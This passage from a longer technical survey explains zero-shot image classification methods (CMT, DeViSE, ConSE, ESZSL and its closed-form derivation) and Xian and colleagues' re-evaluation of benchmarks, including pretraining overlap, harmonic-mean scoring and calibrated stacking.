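Filling in an attribute table by hand is slow for thousands of classes. Rohrbach and colleagues automated the work. They took 811 parts of objects, such as wheels, from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and used web searches and Wikipedia to decide which classes had them. Another option was to replace named attributes with word vectors, describing each class by the embedding of its name. A program learns word vectors from ordinary text, without labels, by predicting which words occur near one another. Word vectors describe classes less well than attributes do, at least for animals. When Akata and colleagues used word vectors in their own method, accuracy on the ten test animals was 32.5%, compared with 48.5% for attributes.

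Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013), trained a small neural network to turn an image into a list of 50 numbers as close as possible, by squared distance, to the word vector of its class. They used CIFAR-10 and withheld two of its ten classes. When the two were cat and truck, choosing the class with the nearer word vector was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method did poorly with cat and dog, because no other class was similar enough to both animals for the network to learn the difference from it.

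They also ran the harder test, in which the system must choose among both seen and unseen classes. Their system first checked whether an image fell close to the training images of any seen class. If it did, an ordinary classifier named it, and if not, the system chose the nearest unseen class name. When the check was set to give 70% accuracy on seen classes, accuracy on unseen classes was between 15% and 30%, depending on the class. The best version of the full system scored 74.25% on all ten classes together, compared with 45.25% for an attribute method with 25 hand-picked attributes. Eight of the ten classes had training images, which makes the score less impressive. The ordinary classifier was right on 82.5% of images from those eight, so it would have scored 66% overall on its own, even though it could never answer "cat" or "truck", the two unseen classes.

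Google researchers tried the idea with thousands of classes. Frome, Corrado and colleagues, in *DeViSE* (2013), started from a neural network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and from word vectors learned from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. They removed the network's last layer and trained a grid of weights M in its place, with the loss

loss = Σⱼ max(0, 0.1 − t_label M v + tⱼ M v)

where v is the network's output for the image, t_label is the word vector of the right label, and the sum runs over the wrong labels, with word vectors tⱼ. The term t_label M v is the bilinear score again, written in the opposite order. The loss is zero when the right label outscores every wrong one by at least 0.1. If the right label scores 0.50 and a wrong one 0.45, that pair adds 0.05. Frome and colleagues also tried squared distance, as Socher and colleagues had used, and got about half the accuracy. They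 explain that the test asks which label is nearest, and squared distance ignores wrong labels that lie nearer to the image than the right one.

Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, used the same word vectors and the same kind of network, but left the network as it was. Their method, ConSE, takes the classifier's T most probable seen classes and averages their word vectors, weighted by probability:

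f(x) = (1/Z) Σₜ p(yₜ | x) s(yₜ)

Here s(yₜ) is the word vector of the t-th most probable class, and Z is the sum of the T probabilities. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.6 for lion and 0.4 for tiger, f(x) lies between the two word vectors, probably near that of "liger", a cross between the two animals. The method predicts the unseen label whose word vector is closest in direction to f(x). This is similar to indirect attribute prediction, with word vectors in place of signatures.

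Both groups tested on ImageNet labels that had no images in the training set, though the labels' names did appear in the Wikipedia text. The easier set had 1,589 labels closely related to the training classes, and the harder one had 20,841. The table gives the percentage of images for which the first answer was right, with T = 10 for ConSE:

| Labels to choose from | DeViSE | ConSE |
|---|---|---|
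| 1,589 unseen | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 1,589 unseen and 1,000 seen | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20,841 unseen | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 20,841 unseen and 1,000 seen | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Guessing among 1,589 labels would be right 0.06% of the time, so both methods had learned something about classes without training images. Norouzi and colleagues think DeViSE fitted the training labels too closely, because it did better than ConSE on the seen classes and worse on the unseen ones. The blending in ConSE contributed little to its top-ranked answers. With T = 1, ConSE only looks up the unseen names nearest to the classifier's single best guess, and it still scored 9.3%.

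The results collapsed when the seen labels were allowed as answers. For ConSE, this happened because when the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one seen class, f(x) is almost exactly that class's own word vector, so the seen label is nearly always the closest. Even then, with all 1,000 seen labels included, the correct unseen label was among ConSE's first five answers for 17.0% of the images in the easier set, compared with 24.7% without them.

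## Romera-Paredes and Torr's one-line method, 2015

By 2014 the more accurate attribute methods took a lot of computing. ALE drew wrong classes one after another and adjusted its weights each time, and Jayaraman and Grauman grew 100 decision trees for every unseen class. In *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015) beat the published results on the standard animal and scene datasets with a formula that fits on one line of code. Their method, ESZSL, uses the same compatibility score as ALE but a different loss and different penalties on large weights, chosen so that the best weights can be calculated directly.

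### Two layers, one of them fixed

The weights of an ordinary linear classifier form a matrix W, with a column for each of the z seen classes and a row for each of the d image features. The scores of an image x are the z numbers in xᵀW.

Romera-Paredes and Torr split the grid into a product:

W = VS

S holds the signatures of the seen classes, one per column, with a row for each of the a attributes. V has d rows and a columns. (V does the job that W did in ALE's compatibility score. Here W is the finished classifier.)

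The product xᵀVS works like a neural network with two linear layers. V turns the image features into one score per attribute, and S combines those into one score per class. Training changes only V, because people have already filled in S. To recognise new classes, a developer replaces S with S_new, which holds the signatures of those classes. In the standard test on animals, S is 85 × 40 and S_new is 85 × 10. The prediction is the class with the largest entry in xᵀVS_new.

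Adding an eleventh test animal would require one more column in S_new and no retraining. CLIP later used the same arrangement, with a text encoder producing the columns from sentences. Jayaraman and Grauman's forests, by contrast, need the signatures of the unseen classes during training.

Like ALE, the method trains V to predict the classes, not the attributes. Romera-Paredes and Torr explained the advantage in a chapter of *Visual Attributes* (Feris, Lampert and Parikh, 2017). An attribute that does little to separate the classes gets a column of small weights in V, so it has little influence on the prediction. This assumes that an attribute is about as reliable for unseen classes as for seen ones. Jayaraman and Grauman's results give some reason to doubt that, since their forests did much better when the detectors' errors were measured on the unseen classes.

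### The loss and its penalties

Let X hold the m training images, one per column. Y has a row for each image and a column for each seen class, with +1 where the image belongs to the class and −1 elsewhere. ESZSL looks for the V that minimises

‖XᵀVS − Y‖² + γ‖VS‖² + λ‖XᵀV‖² + β‖V‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries in a grid, and γ, λ and β are positive numbers that set the strength of the penalties. The first term is the squared loss. It pushes the score of a horse photograph towards 1 for "horse" and towards −1 for every other seen class.

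The penalty γ‖VS‖² discourages long columns in VS, each of which is the weight vector of one seen class. If one of these vectors were much longer than the rest, that class's scores would vary more than the others', making the comparison between classes unfair. Romera-Paredes and Torr wanted the vectors to have similar lengths, even when some classes have far more training images than others. Because the penalty only discourages long vectors, it encourages similar lengths without guaranteeing them.

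The penalty λ‖XᵀV‖² does something similar for the images. Each row of XᵀV contains one training image's attribute scores. Keeping these scores small limits how much they vary between images, so V should depend less on the particular mix of training images and work better on others. The last penalty, β‖V‖², is weight decay, which keeps individual weights small.

Upadhyay's slides, titled *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach To Zero-Shot Learning*, explain the penalties more plainly, as a way to give every image and every signature a comparable effect on the weights. DeViSE and ALE have no such penalties in their losses. According to Xian and colleagues, they rely on stopping training early, which also keeps the weights from fitting the seen classes too closely.

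### Deriving the formula

The loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, so the best V is the one at which the derivative is zero. For any fixed grids A and B, half the derivative of ‖AVB − Y‖² with respect to V is Aᵀ(AVB − Y)Bᵀ. Applying this rule to each of the four terms gives

X(XᵀVS − Y)Sᵀ + γVSSᵀ + λXXᵀV + βV = 0

Moving the part without V to the other side gives

XXᵀVSSᵀ + γVSSᵀ + λXXᵀV + βV = XYSᵀ

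V sits in the middle of some products and at the end of others, so it is not obvious how to isolate it. Niu, Cai and Veeraraghavan (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping*, write out this step and show that the solution depends on setting β = γλ. With that choice, the left side is the result of multiplying out a product:

(XXᵀ + γI) V (SSᵀ + λI) = XYSᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverses of the two brackets leaves V on its own:

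V = (XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹ XYSᵀ (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Both inverses exist whenever γ and λ are positive. In the programming language Matlab, with g and l for the two constants, training takes one line:

`V = (X*X' + g*eye(d)) \ (X*Y*S') / (S*S' + l*eye(a));`

Because β = γλ, developers have only two numbers to tune, though they cannot choose the strength of the weight decay separately. An exact solution still exists for other values of β, but it no longer splits into a part for the images and a part for the signatures.

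The number of training images hardly affects the difficulty of the calculation, because XXᵀ has d rows and columns however many images there are. Romera-Paredes and Torr also give a kernel version, which replaces the image features with a grid K of similarities between training images. In that version V = XA, with

A = (K + γI)⁻¹ YSᵀ (SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This allows more flexible comparisons between images, but K has a row and a column for every training image, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the training set.

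### A zebra worked by hand

A small example uses four attributes and three seen animals:

| Class | Stripes | Plain | Hooves | Paws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiger (seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lion (seen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra (unseen) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose there is one training image of each seen animal, and its four features equal the animal's signature. Then X and S are the same grid. Y has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. With γ = λ = 1, the formula gives this V, in units of 1/63:

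| Image feature | Stripes | Plain | Hooves | Paws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 16 | −16 | 2 | −2 |
| Plain | −16 | 7 | −2 | −7 |
| Hooves | 2 | −2 | 16 | −16 |
| Paws | −2 | −7 | −16 | 7 |

A zebra image has the features stripes and hooves. Adding the rows for those two features and dividing by 63 gives the image's attribute scores: 0.286 for stripes, −0.286 for plain, 0.286 for hooves and −0.286 for paws. To score a class, the model adds the scores of the attributes in the class's signature. Zebra gets 0.286 + 0.286 = 0.571. Horse and tiger each have one attribute that scores 0.286 and one that scores −0.286, so both get 0. Lion gets −0.571.

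The −16 entry for hooves and paws comes from the training classes, none of which has both, so seeing hooves counts against any animal with paws. The zebra also scores higher than the three seen animals in this example, but photographs are much harder because their features don't detect attributes perfectly.

All four signatures contain two attributes, so they have the same length. Romera-Paredes and Torr point out in the chapter that when signatures have the same length, the class with the highest score is also the one whose signature is nearest to the image's attribute scores. ESZSL therefore picks a class here in the same way as the 2009 classifier of Palatucci and colleagues.

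### Two regressions in a row

The formula has another reading, which shows where the zebra's classifier comes from. The weight vector of a new class with signature s is Vs, and its factors fall into two groups:

Vs = [(XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹ XY] · [Sᵀ(SSᵀ + λI)⁻¹ s]

The left group is ridge regression, the standard method of fitting a linear model by squared error with a penalty on large weights. It uses no attributes and produces an ordinary classifier for each seen class. The right group is another ridge regression, which works on the signatures and produces one number per seen class. This number determines how much that class's classifier contributes to the new one.

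For the zebra, the weights are 3/7 for horse, 3/7 for tiger and −2/7 for lion. The ordinary classifiers give the zebra image scores of 0.286 for horse, 0.286 for tiger and −1.143 for lion. The weighted sum of these scores is again 0.571, and more than half of it comes from the image's very low score for lion. ConSE and indirect attribute prediction also build new classes out of seen ones, but they use probabilities as weights, which are never negative, whereas ESZSL takes its weights from the description of the new class, and these can be negative.

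Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression*, analyse the kernel version in this form and note that two groups proposed it independently. The other proposal appeared in *A two-step learning approach for solving full and almost full cold start* (2014). In recommender systems, "cold start" is the problem of making predictions for a customer or product with no ratings yet. In a full cold start, the target has no labelled data, so the problem is the same as recognising an unseen class.

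Stock and colleagues also prove that the method is consistent, meaning that with a sufficiently flexible kernel, its error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow. The guaranteed speed depends on the number of training images or the number of training classes, whichever is smaller. For the animals, the smaller number is the 40 classes, since there are more than 24,000 photographs. Larochelle and colleagues had run into the same limit with their six proteins.

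### An error bound from domain adaptation

Romera-Paredes and Torr also looked for a limit on the errors that such a model makes on unseen classes. They took it from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then work on another. To apply it, they rewrote the compatibility score as an ordinary linear score:

xᵀVs = Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ · xᵢsⱼ

The method's features are the products of every image feature xᵢ with every attribute value sⱼ. Each input is a pair of an image and a class, and the correct output is yes if the image shows that class. This is the input-space view of Larochelle and colleagues, but with products instead of concatenation, which doesn't work with a linear model.

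Pairs that use the signatures of seen classes are the training domain, and pairs that use those of unseen classes are the test domain. A theorem by Blitzer and colleagues then gives, with high probability,

error on unseen pairs ≤ error on seen pairs + ½D + E + C

D measures how well a classifier built from two linear classifiers could tell the two kinds of pair apart. It runs from 0, when the two are indistinguishable, to 2, when the classifier separates them perfectly. E is the smallest total error a single linear classifier could make on the two domains together. C accounts for the limited sample and shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

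If the test classes have the same signatures as the training classes, D is 0. If one linear classifier is also right on both domains, E is 0 too, and the bound becomes the ordinary one for a classifier tested on the classes it was trained on. At the other extreme, every test signature is orthogonal to every training signature, meaning that the products of their entries sum to zero. If signatures have no negative numbers, this happens only when the new classes share no attributes with the seen classes. When the signatures are orthogonal, the right side of the bound is greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. The formula for V is uninformative too, since it gives every test class a score of exactly 0 for every image.

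Real problems lie between these extremes, and Romera-Paredes and Torr left open how D depends on the two sets of signatures. They also assumed that training and test images come from the same distribution, which they admit is often untrue. Photographs of new animals differ from photographs of old ones in more than their signatures. The pairs are also not independent samples, since the same image appears in many of them, a difficulty Stock and colleagues raise for pairwise learning in general.

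Even a small error on pairs can be uninformative. With ten test animals, a model that answers "no" to every pair is wrong only 10% of the time, although it never names an animal. Upadhyay saw no practical use for the bound, so left it out of the main presentation, and found no other papers that had used the approach to compute a bound.

The assumption about images overlooks what Niu and colleagues call projection domain shift, in which the relationship between image features and attributes changes from class to class. Zebras and pigs both have tails, but the tails look very different. Niu and colleagues extend ESZSL by fitting a separate V for each unseen class. They weight errors on each seen class in proportion to the similarity between its signature and that of the unseen class, measured by the angle between them. In the example above, horse and tiger would each count half and lion not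 at all when fitting the V for zebra. Unlike ESZSL, this method requires more training for each new class. For tests with many classes, Niu and colleagues therefore also designed a neural network that trains once and then adapts the image features to each new description.

### Tests on artificial data

Romera-Paredes and Torr ran their first experiments on data they generated. Each class had 50 examples and a signature of 100 attributes, each set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. To make an example, they added a little random noise to the class's signature, then used a random matrix to turn the 100 values into 10 features. Having far fewer features than attributes makes the attributes hard to tell apart, as they often are in real images. They tested on 100 new classes.

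Romera-Paredes and Torr varied the number of training classes from 50 to 500. ESZSL was more accurate than direct attribute prediction throughout, and with 100 training classes it beat direct attribute prediction with 500. ESZSL's accuracy stopped improving after about 200 classes. In another experiment, they replaced between 5 and 45 of the attributes with coin flips, so they carried no information about the classes. ESZSL still performed well, which fits the claim that it learns to give useless attributes small weights.

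This setting favoured ESZSL, a linear model, because the features were a linear function of the attributes plus noise. Direct attribute prediction depends on judging each attribute separately, which is nearly impossible when 10 numbers encode 100 attributes. The experiment confirms that ESZSL works as intended, but photographs are a fairer test.

### Tests on photographs

To choose γ and λ, Romera-Paredes and Torr held out all the images of a random fifth of the seen classes and tried powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. Holding out whole classes makes the tuning resemble the final test, in which every class is new. They then used the best values to train on all the seen classes.

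They first compared ESZSL with the 2013 version of ALE on the animals. Both methods used DeCAF features, which come from a neural network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the ten test animals, in percent, was:

| Training images | ALE | ESZSL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.30 | 33.09 |
| 1,000 | 38.57 | 42.44 |
| 2,000 | 40.21 | 44.82 |

With 2,000 images, ALE took more than 11 hours to train and ESZSL took 4.12 seconds. The comparison used less than a tenth of the available training images, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate with all of them. Akata and colleagues later reported 48.5% accuracy for ALE, using different image features.

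With all the training images and the same DeCAF features, ESZSL reached 50.37%. A version that kept only the weight decay, with γ and λ set to zero in the loss, reached 45.02%. The two unusual penalties together added about five points, but the test removed both at once, so it does not show which mattered more. The result may also help explain why squared error had looked weak in Akata and colleagues' tests. Its accuracy there was close to that of ESZSL without the penalties, although the image features were again different.

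For the main comparison, Romera-Paredes and Torr used the same three collections, older image features and division into seen and unseen classes as Jayaraman and Grauman. The table gives accuracy on the unseen classes in percent, and the last column shows the better of two versions of ESZSL:

| Collection | Seen classes | Attributes | Direct attribute prediction | Jayaraman and Grauman | ESZSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
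| Animals with Attributes | 40 | 85 | 40.50 | 43.01 | 49.30 |
| aPascal/aYahoo objects | 20 | 65 | 18.12 | 26.02 | 27.27 |
| SUN scenes | 707 | 102 | 52.50 | 56.18 | about 66 |

On the animals, ESZSL also slightly exceeded the 48.7% that Jayaraman and Grauman had reached with unnamed attributes discovered by a program. The largest gain was on the scenes, where the test classes included a mineshaft, a shoe shop and a flea market. Romera-Paredes and Torr report this gain as 17% relative to the earlier score, which is between nine and ten percentage points.

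The standard version of ESZSL did not beat direct attribute prediction on the objects. Romera-Paredes and Torr suggest that 20 seen classes are too few for 65 attributes. The algebra supports this, because V can use only the part of a new signature that is a linear combination of the seen ones, and 20 signatures can vary in at most 20 independent ways. But the explanation is probably incomplete, since ESZSL did well on the animals, which also have fewer seen classes (40) than attributes (85).

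Their remedy was to use more signatures. In the object collection, people had labelled the attributes of each image separately, and a class's signature is the average over its images. The modified version, ESZSL-AS (for "all signatures"), skips this averaging and treats every training image as its own class with its own signature. S then has as many columns as there are training images, and Y drops out of the formula. At test time the model still uses the class averages.

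This version, ESZSL-AS, produced the 27.27% in the table. It beat Jayaraman and Grauman's method by 1.25 points, less than the 1.62-point standard deviation across its 20 runs, so some of those runs probably did worse than the older method. On the scenes, which already had seven times as many seen classes as attributes, this version was less accurate than the standard one. ESZSL-AS cannot run on the animals, because their attributes are labeled only for whole classes.

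The side information for the objects and scenes was closer to labelled examples than the side information for the animals. The students who rated the animals in 1991 relied on general knowledge. For the objects and scenes, each class's attributes were averaged over its images, and for the unseen classes those were the test images. Somebody therefore had to mark the attributes in photographs of mineshafts before the model could recognise a mineshaft without training on any images of one.

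## Xian and colleagues re-test the field, 2016 to 2018

After ESZSL, researchers published more zero-shot methods for images every year, but their scores were hard to compare because groups used different image features, test classes and ways of averaging. Xian and colleagues therefore ran ten methods under one set of rules and published the results in 2017 as *Zero-Shot Learning – The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They also found that the networks that produced the image features had trained on labelled photographs of some of the supposedly unseen classes in the standard tests.

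### Test classes in the pretraining data

By then most methods took their image features from a neural network, usually one pretrained as an ordinary classifier on about 1.3 million labelled photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. The division into seen and unseen classes applied only to the later step of matching those features to class descriptions.

Xian and colleagues compared the test classes of four collections with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The fourth collection, CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species.

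| Collection | Test classes | Test classes among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 10 | 6 (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig, hippopotamus) |
| aPascal/aYahoo objects | 12 | 7 (monkey, wolf, zebra, mug, building, bag, carriage) |
| SUN scenes | 72 | 6 (restaurant, supermarket, planetarium, tent, market, bridge) |
| CUB birds | 50 | 1 (indigo bunting) |

A network pretrained on labelled pandas has already learned to distinguish pandas from chimpanzees. The zero-shot method then only has to connect that knowledge with the panda's signature, which is much easier than recognising an animal that no part of the system has trained on. Every method was more accurate on the test classes that were also in the pretraining data than on the others. Xian and colleagues argue that feature extraction is part of training, so pretraining the network on a test class breaks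 the zero-shot condition.

This problem affects the 50.37% that Romera-Paredes and Torr reported for ESZSL on the Animals with Attributes dataset using DeCAF features, but not the 49.30% in their main comparison, because that comparison used older, hand-designed features.

Other pretraining collections could cause the same problem. SynC, a 2016 method, builds the classifier for an unseen class by blending base classifiers. Its developers took scene features from a network pretrained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs that includes test classes from SUN. SynC scored 62.8% on SUN with those features and 59.1% with features from an ImageNet network.

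### Ten candidate classes or seventy-two

The standard test on the SUN scene dataset has 72 unseen classes, but Romera-Paredes and Torr tested their method, ESZSL, on a version with 10. When Xian and colleagues re-ran ESZSL, it scored 64.3% with 10 classes and 57.3% with 72. The lower score is arguably the better result, since random guessing would score 10% with 10 classes and 1.4% with 72.

The two runs also used different image features. The first used features that Romera-Paredes and Torr had supplied, and the second used newer ones from a network called ResNet. The newer features raised direct attribute prediction's score on the scenes from 22.1% to 38.9%, so the extra classes probably lowered ESZSL's score by more than the seven points between its two runs.

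Choosing settings, such as the penalties γ and λ in ESZSL, carried another risk. A researcher who tries many values and keeps the one that scores best on the test classes has let labelled images of those classes influence the model. Xian and colleagues warn against this without naming any paper that did it. The developers of SSE, which represents images and classes as mixtures of seen classes, had reported 76.3% on the animals. Xian and colleagues got 64.9%, and only 73.8% even when they deliberately tuned the settings on the test classes.

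Scores also depended on how researchers averaged them. Accuracy per image is the share of all test images that the model gets right, so classes with many photographs count for more. Accuracy per class gives every class the same weight:

accuracy per class = (1/C) Σ_c (correct predictions in class c / images in class c)

where C is the number of test classes. Suppose a test has 1,645 photographs of horses and 100 of moles, and a model is right on 90% of the horses and 10% of the moles. It scores 85% per image but only 50% per class. The difference is usually smaller in practice. The developers of SAE, a 2017 method, reported 84.7% on the animals per image, and Xian and colleagues calculate that the same result is 82.0% per class.

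### New splits and lower scores

Xian and colleagues drew new divisions into seen and unseen classes, called the Proposed Splits, in which no unseen class is among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The number of unseen classes in each collection stayed the same. Their rules require researchers to choose settings on separate validation classes, which in the animal collection are 13 of the 40 seen classes, and to compute accuracy for each class before averaging. All methods in the re-test used the same image features, a list of 2,048 numbers from ResNet for each image. Xian and colleagues also held back about a fifth of the photographs of seen classes for testing, whereas the old splits had used all of them for training.

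They tested direct attribute prediction, ConSE, DeViSE, ALE, ESZSL, SSE and SynC, as well as CMT, the network of Socher and colleagues. The other two methods were relatives of ALE. SJE corrects only the highest-scoring wrong class for each image, and LATEM learns several grids of weights and uses whichever gives the highest score. The table shows accuracy on unseen classes in percent, with only unseen classes as possible answers:

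| Method | Animals, old split | Animals, new split | Objects, old split | Objects, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 57.1 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| ConSE | 63.6 | 45.6 | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| CMT | 58.9 | 39.5 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| SSE | 68.8 | 60.1 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| LATEM | 74.8 | 55.1 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 30.9 | 39.7 |
| DeViSE | 72.9 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 39.8 |
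| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| ESZSL | 74.7 | 58.2 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| SynC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 23.9 |

Every method lost between 9 and 20 points on the animals. Scores on the birds and scenes changed much less, which fits the smaller overlap in those datasets. ESZSL, for example, fell from 55.1% to 53.9% on the birds and from 57.3% to 54.5% on the scenes.

The results on the objects are harder to explain. More than half of the old test classes had been in the pretraining data, yet eight of the ten methods scored higher on the new split. A new split changes which classes the model must recognise as well as whether the network has trained on them, and some sets of classes are easier to tell apart or more similar to the seen ones. Changpinyo and colleagues (2018), in *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning*, point out that when classes are very different from one another,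 as the animals are, the difficulty of the task can vary greatly between splits. Some of the drop in accuracy on the animals may therefore come from harder test classes. The re-test does not separate this effect from that of pretraining, although the higher accuracy on overlapping classes shows that pretraining contributed.

The order of the methods changed too. On the animals, ALE scored best under the old split and SJE under the new one. Xian and colleagues also ranked the methods across all four collections, choosing the settings on three different sets of validation classes. SynC ranked highest on the old splits. On the new ones, ALE ranked highest, followed by DeViSE and SJE, and all three are trained to score the right class above the wrong ones. Direct attribute prediction, CMT and ConSE, which are not trained this way, came last.

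Rankings on the animal and object datasets need some caution, because a method's score there could vary noticeably with the choice of validation classes. Scores on the bird and scene datasets were stable. Xian and colleagues consider the object dataset too small to be conclusive by itself.

### Twenty thousand classes

ImageNet needed no repair, because its seen classes are the same 1,000 that the network trained on. The other classes, more than 20,000 of them, have no attribute table, so Xian and colleagues described each one by the word vector of its name. They tested on all of these classes and on two smaller sets, made up of the classes within two or three steps of a seen class in ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. Accuracy per class, in percent, was:

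| Method | Within two steps (1,509 classes) | Within three steps (7,678 classes) | All unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynC | 9.26 | 2.29 | 0.96 |
| ConSE | 7.63 | 2.18 | 0.95 |
| ESZSL | 6.35 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| ALE | 5.38 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| DeViSE | 5.25 | 1.29 | 0.49 |

No method reached 1% accuracy on the full set. The best score was nearly 200 times the roughly 0.005% expected from guessing, but still far too low to be useful. ConSE came second here after ranking among the worst on the small collections. Xian and colleagues suggest that SynC may handle vague descriptions well, though they add that SynC's developers supplied the word vectors and may have tuned them for SynC.

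Zero-shot methods are most needed for rare things that few people have photographed or can label, and these were the classes where they did worst. SynC scored 15.83% on the 500 unseen classes with the most images and 5.83% on the 500 with the fewest. (The second figure is a rough one, since those classes have about one image each.)

Better class descriptions improved the results. Changpinyo and colleagues used a method that predicts the average image features of a class from its description, then uses the prediction as an improved description. With word vectors like those in the re-test, the method scored 1.29% on all the unseen classes. Training the word vectors for longer and adding each class's position in the hierarchy raised the score to 2.18%.

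### Seen classes as possible answers

All the scores so far come from the easier test, in which only unseen classes are possible answers. The generalized test also includes seen classes as possible answers, so a model must choose among all 50 animals instead of ten.

Xian and colleagues ran this test on the models they had already trained. It produces two accuracies, one for photographs of unseen classes and one for held-back photographs of seen classes. On the animals, ESZSL was right on 6.6% of the unseen classes and 75.6% of the seen ones. The ordinary average of these is 41.1%, which sounds respectable for a model that almost never recognises a new animal. Xian and colleagues therefore combined them with the harmonic mean, H:

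H = 2 × seen × unseen / (seen + unseen)

For ESZSL this is 2 × 75.6 × 6.6 / (75.6 + 6.6) = 12.1%. The harmonic mean of two numbers can never be more than twice the smaller one, so a model cannot make up for failing on unseen classes by doing well on seen ones. The choice of average changes the ranking, as these results for the animals show:

| Method | Unseen classes, 10 possible answers | Unseen classes, 50 possible answers | Seen classes, 50 possible answers | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
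|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 44.1 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| ConSE | 45.6 | 0.4 | 88.6 | 44.5 | 0.8 |
| ESZSL | 58.2 | 6.6 | 75.6 | 41.1 | 12.1 |
| SynC | 54.0 | 8.9 | 87.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
| ALE | 59.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 46.5 | 27.5 |

Direct attribute prediction recognised none of the new animals, but it would still beat ESZSL by the ordinary average. ALE had the highest harmonic mean on the animals, birds and scenes, but its accuracy on the new animals was only 16.8%. On the objects, the best method was a version of CMT that first checks whether an image looks like any seen class, as Socher and colleagues had proposed. The check also raised CMT's harmonic mean on the animals from 1.8% to 15.3%.

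### Why unseen images go to seen classes

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) had measured this bias a year earlier, on the old splits, in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*. One version of SynC had 73.4% accuracy on the ten unseen animals when it could choose only from those ten. When it could also choose from the 40 seen animals, its accuracy on the unseen animals fell to 0.4%, while its accuracy on the seen animals stayed at 81.0%.

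They attribute the collapse to classes missing from the training data. The horse classifier learns to reject tigers and cows, but the training set has no zebras, so the classifier never learns to reject them and gives them a high score.

Their remedy, called calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before comparing:

prediction = the class c with the largest f_c(x) − γ · [c is seen]

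f_c(x) is the model's score for class c, and the square bracket is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. (This γ is unrelated to the penalty γ in ESZSL.) Suppose a photograph of a zebra scores 0.62 for horse and 0.55 for zebra. With γ = 0.1, the horse score drops to 0.52, and the model correctly answers "zebra". A clear photograph of a horse, with 0.90 for horse and 0.50 for zebra, is still classified as a horse. But a dim photograph of a horse, with 0.58 for horse and 0.51 for zebra, is now misclassified as a zebra. Raising γ therefore trades accuracy on seen classes for accuracy on unseen ones. A very large γ rules out the seen classes altogether, which brings back the easier test with only unseen classes as answers. A very negative γ rules out the unseen classes.

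Plotting the pair of accuracies for each value of γ gives a curve. Chao and colleagues measure the area under this curve, which does not depend on any one choice of γ. A perfect model would score 1. Calibrated stacking also did better than two kinds of novelty check similar to the one Socher and colleagues had used. For ESZSL on the animals, the area was 0.449 with calibrated stacking, and 0.358 and 0.331 with the two checks.

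A developer who needs one value of γ cannot tune it on the unseen classes, so Chao and colleagues choose it using only seen classes. They divide the seen classes into five groups, train on most of the images from four of them, and test on the remaining images from those four together with images from the fifth, which stands in for the unseen classes. They repeat this until each group has served as the fifth. They also describe γ as a guess about how often new classes will appear, so a value that works well on a benchmark may not suit a camera that records mostly familiar animals.

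### The effect of one constant

Changpinyo and colleagues applied calibrated stacking to many of the re-tested methods, using the new splits and the same ResNet features. The table gives their results on the animals in percent, with the uncalibrated harmonic means from the re-test for comparison:

| Method | Harmonic mean, uncalibrated | Unseen classes, calibrated | Seen classes, calibrated | Harmonic mean, calibrated |
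|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 0.0 | 37.8 | 63.9 | 47.5 |
| ConSE | 0.8 | 37.8 | 59.9 | 46.4 |
| ESZSL | 12.1 | 50.4 | 70.7 | 58.8 |
| LATEM | 13.3 | 48.5 | 78.3 | 60.0 |
| ALE | 27.5 | 48.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 |

ESZSL gave up about five points on the seen classes and gained 44 on the unseen ones. Its weights contained most of the information needed to recognise the new animals, but the seen classes always outscored them. (Changpinyo and colleagues trained the calibrated models themselves, so small differences between the columns may have other causes.)

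ALE's lead over ESZSL shrank from more than 15 points to less than one. Changpinyo and colleagues conclude that the harmonic mean can mislead without calibration, because it gives higher scores to methods that happen to lean towards unseen classes. That criticism applies to the generalized ranking in the 2017 re-test, which measured each method's bias at its default setting as well as how much it had learned about the new classes. Changpinyo and colleagues recommend reporting both the calibrated harmonic mean and the area under the curve, since the two don't always agree.

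### How many photographs a description is worth

Even with calibration, zero-shot models did much worse than classifiers trained on labelled images of every class. Chao and colleagues suspected that weak descriptions caused most of the gap. To test this, they replaced each class's description with the average image features of labelled photographs of that class, and left the rest of SynC unchanged. The results use labelled photographs of the unseen classes, so they are not zero-shot, but they can be used to estimate how many photographs of a class are as useful as its description.

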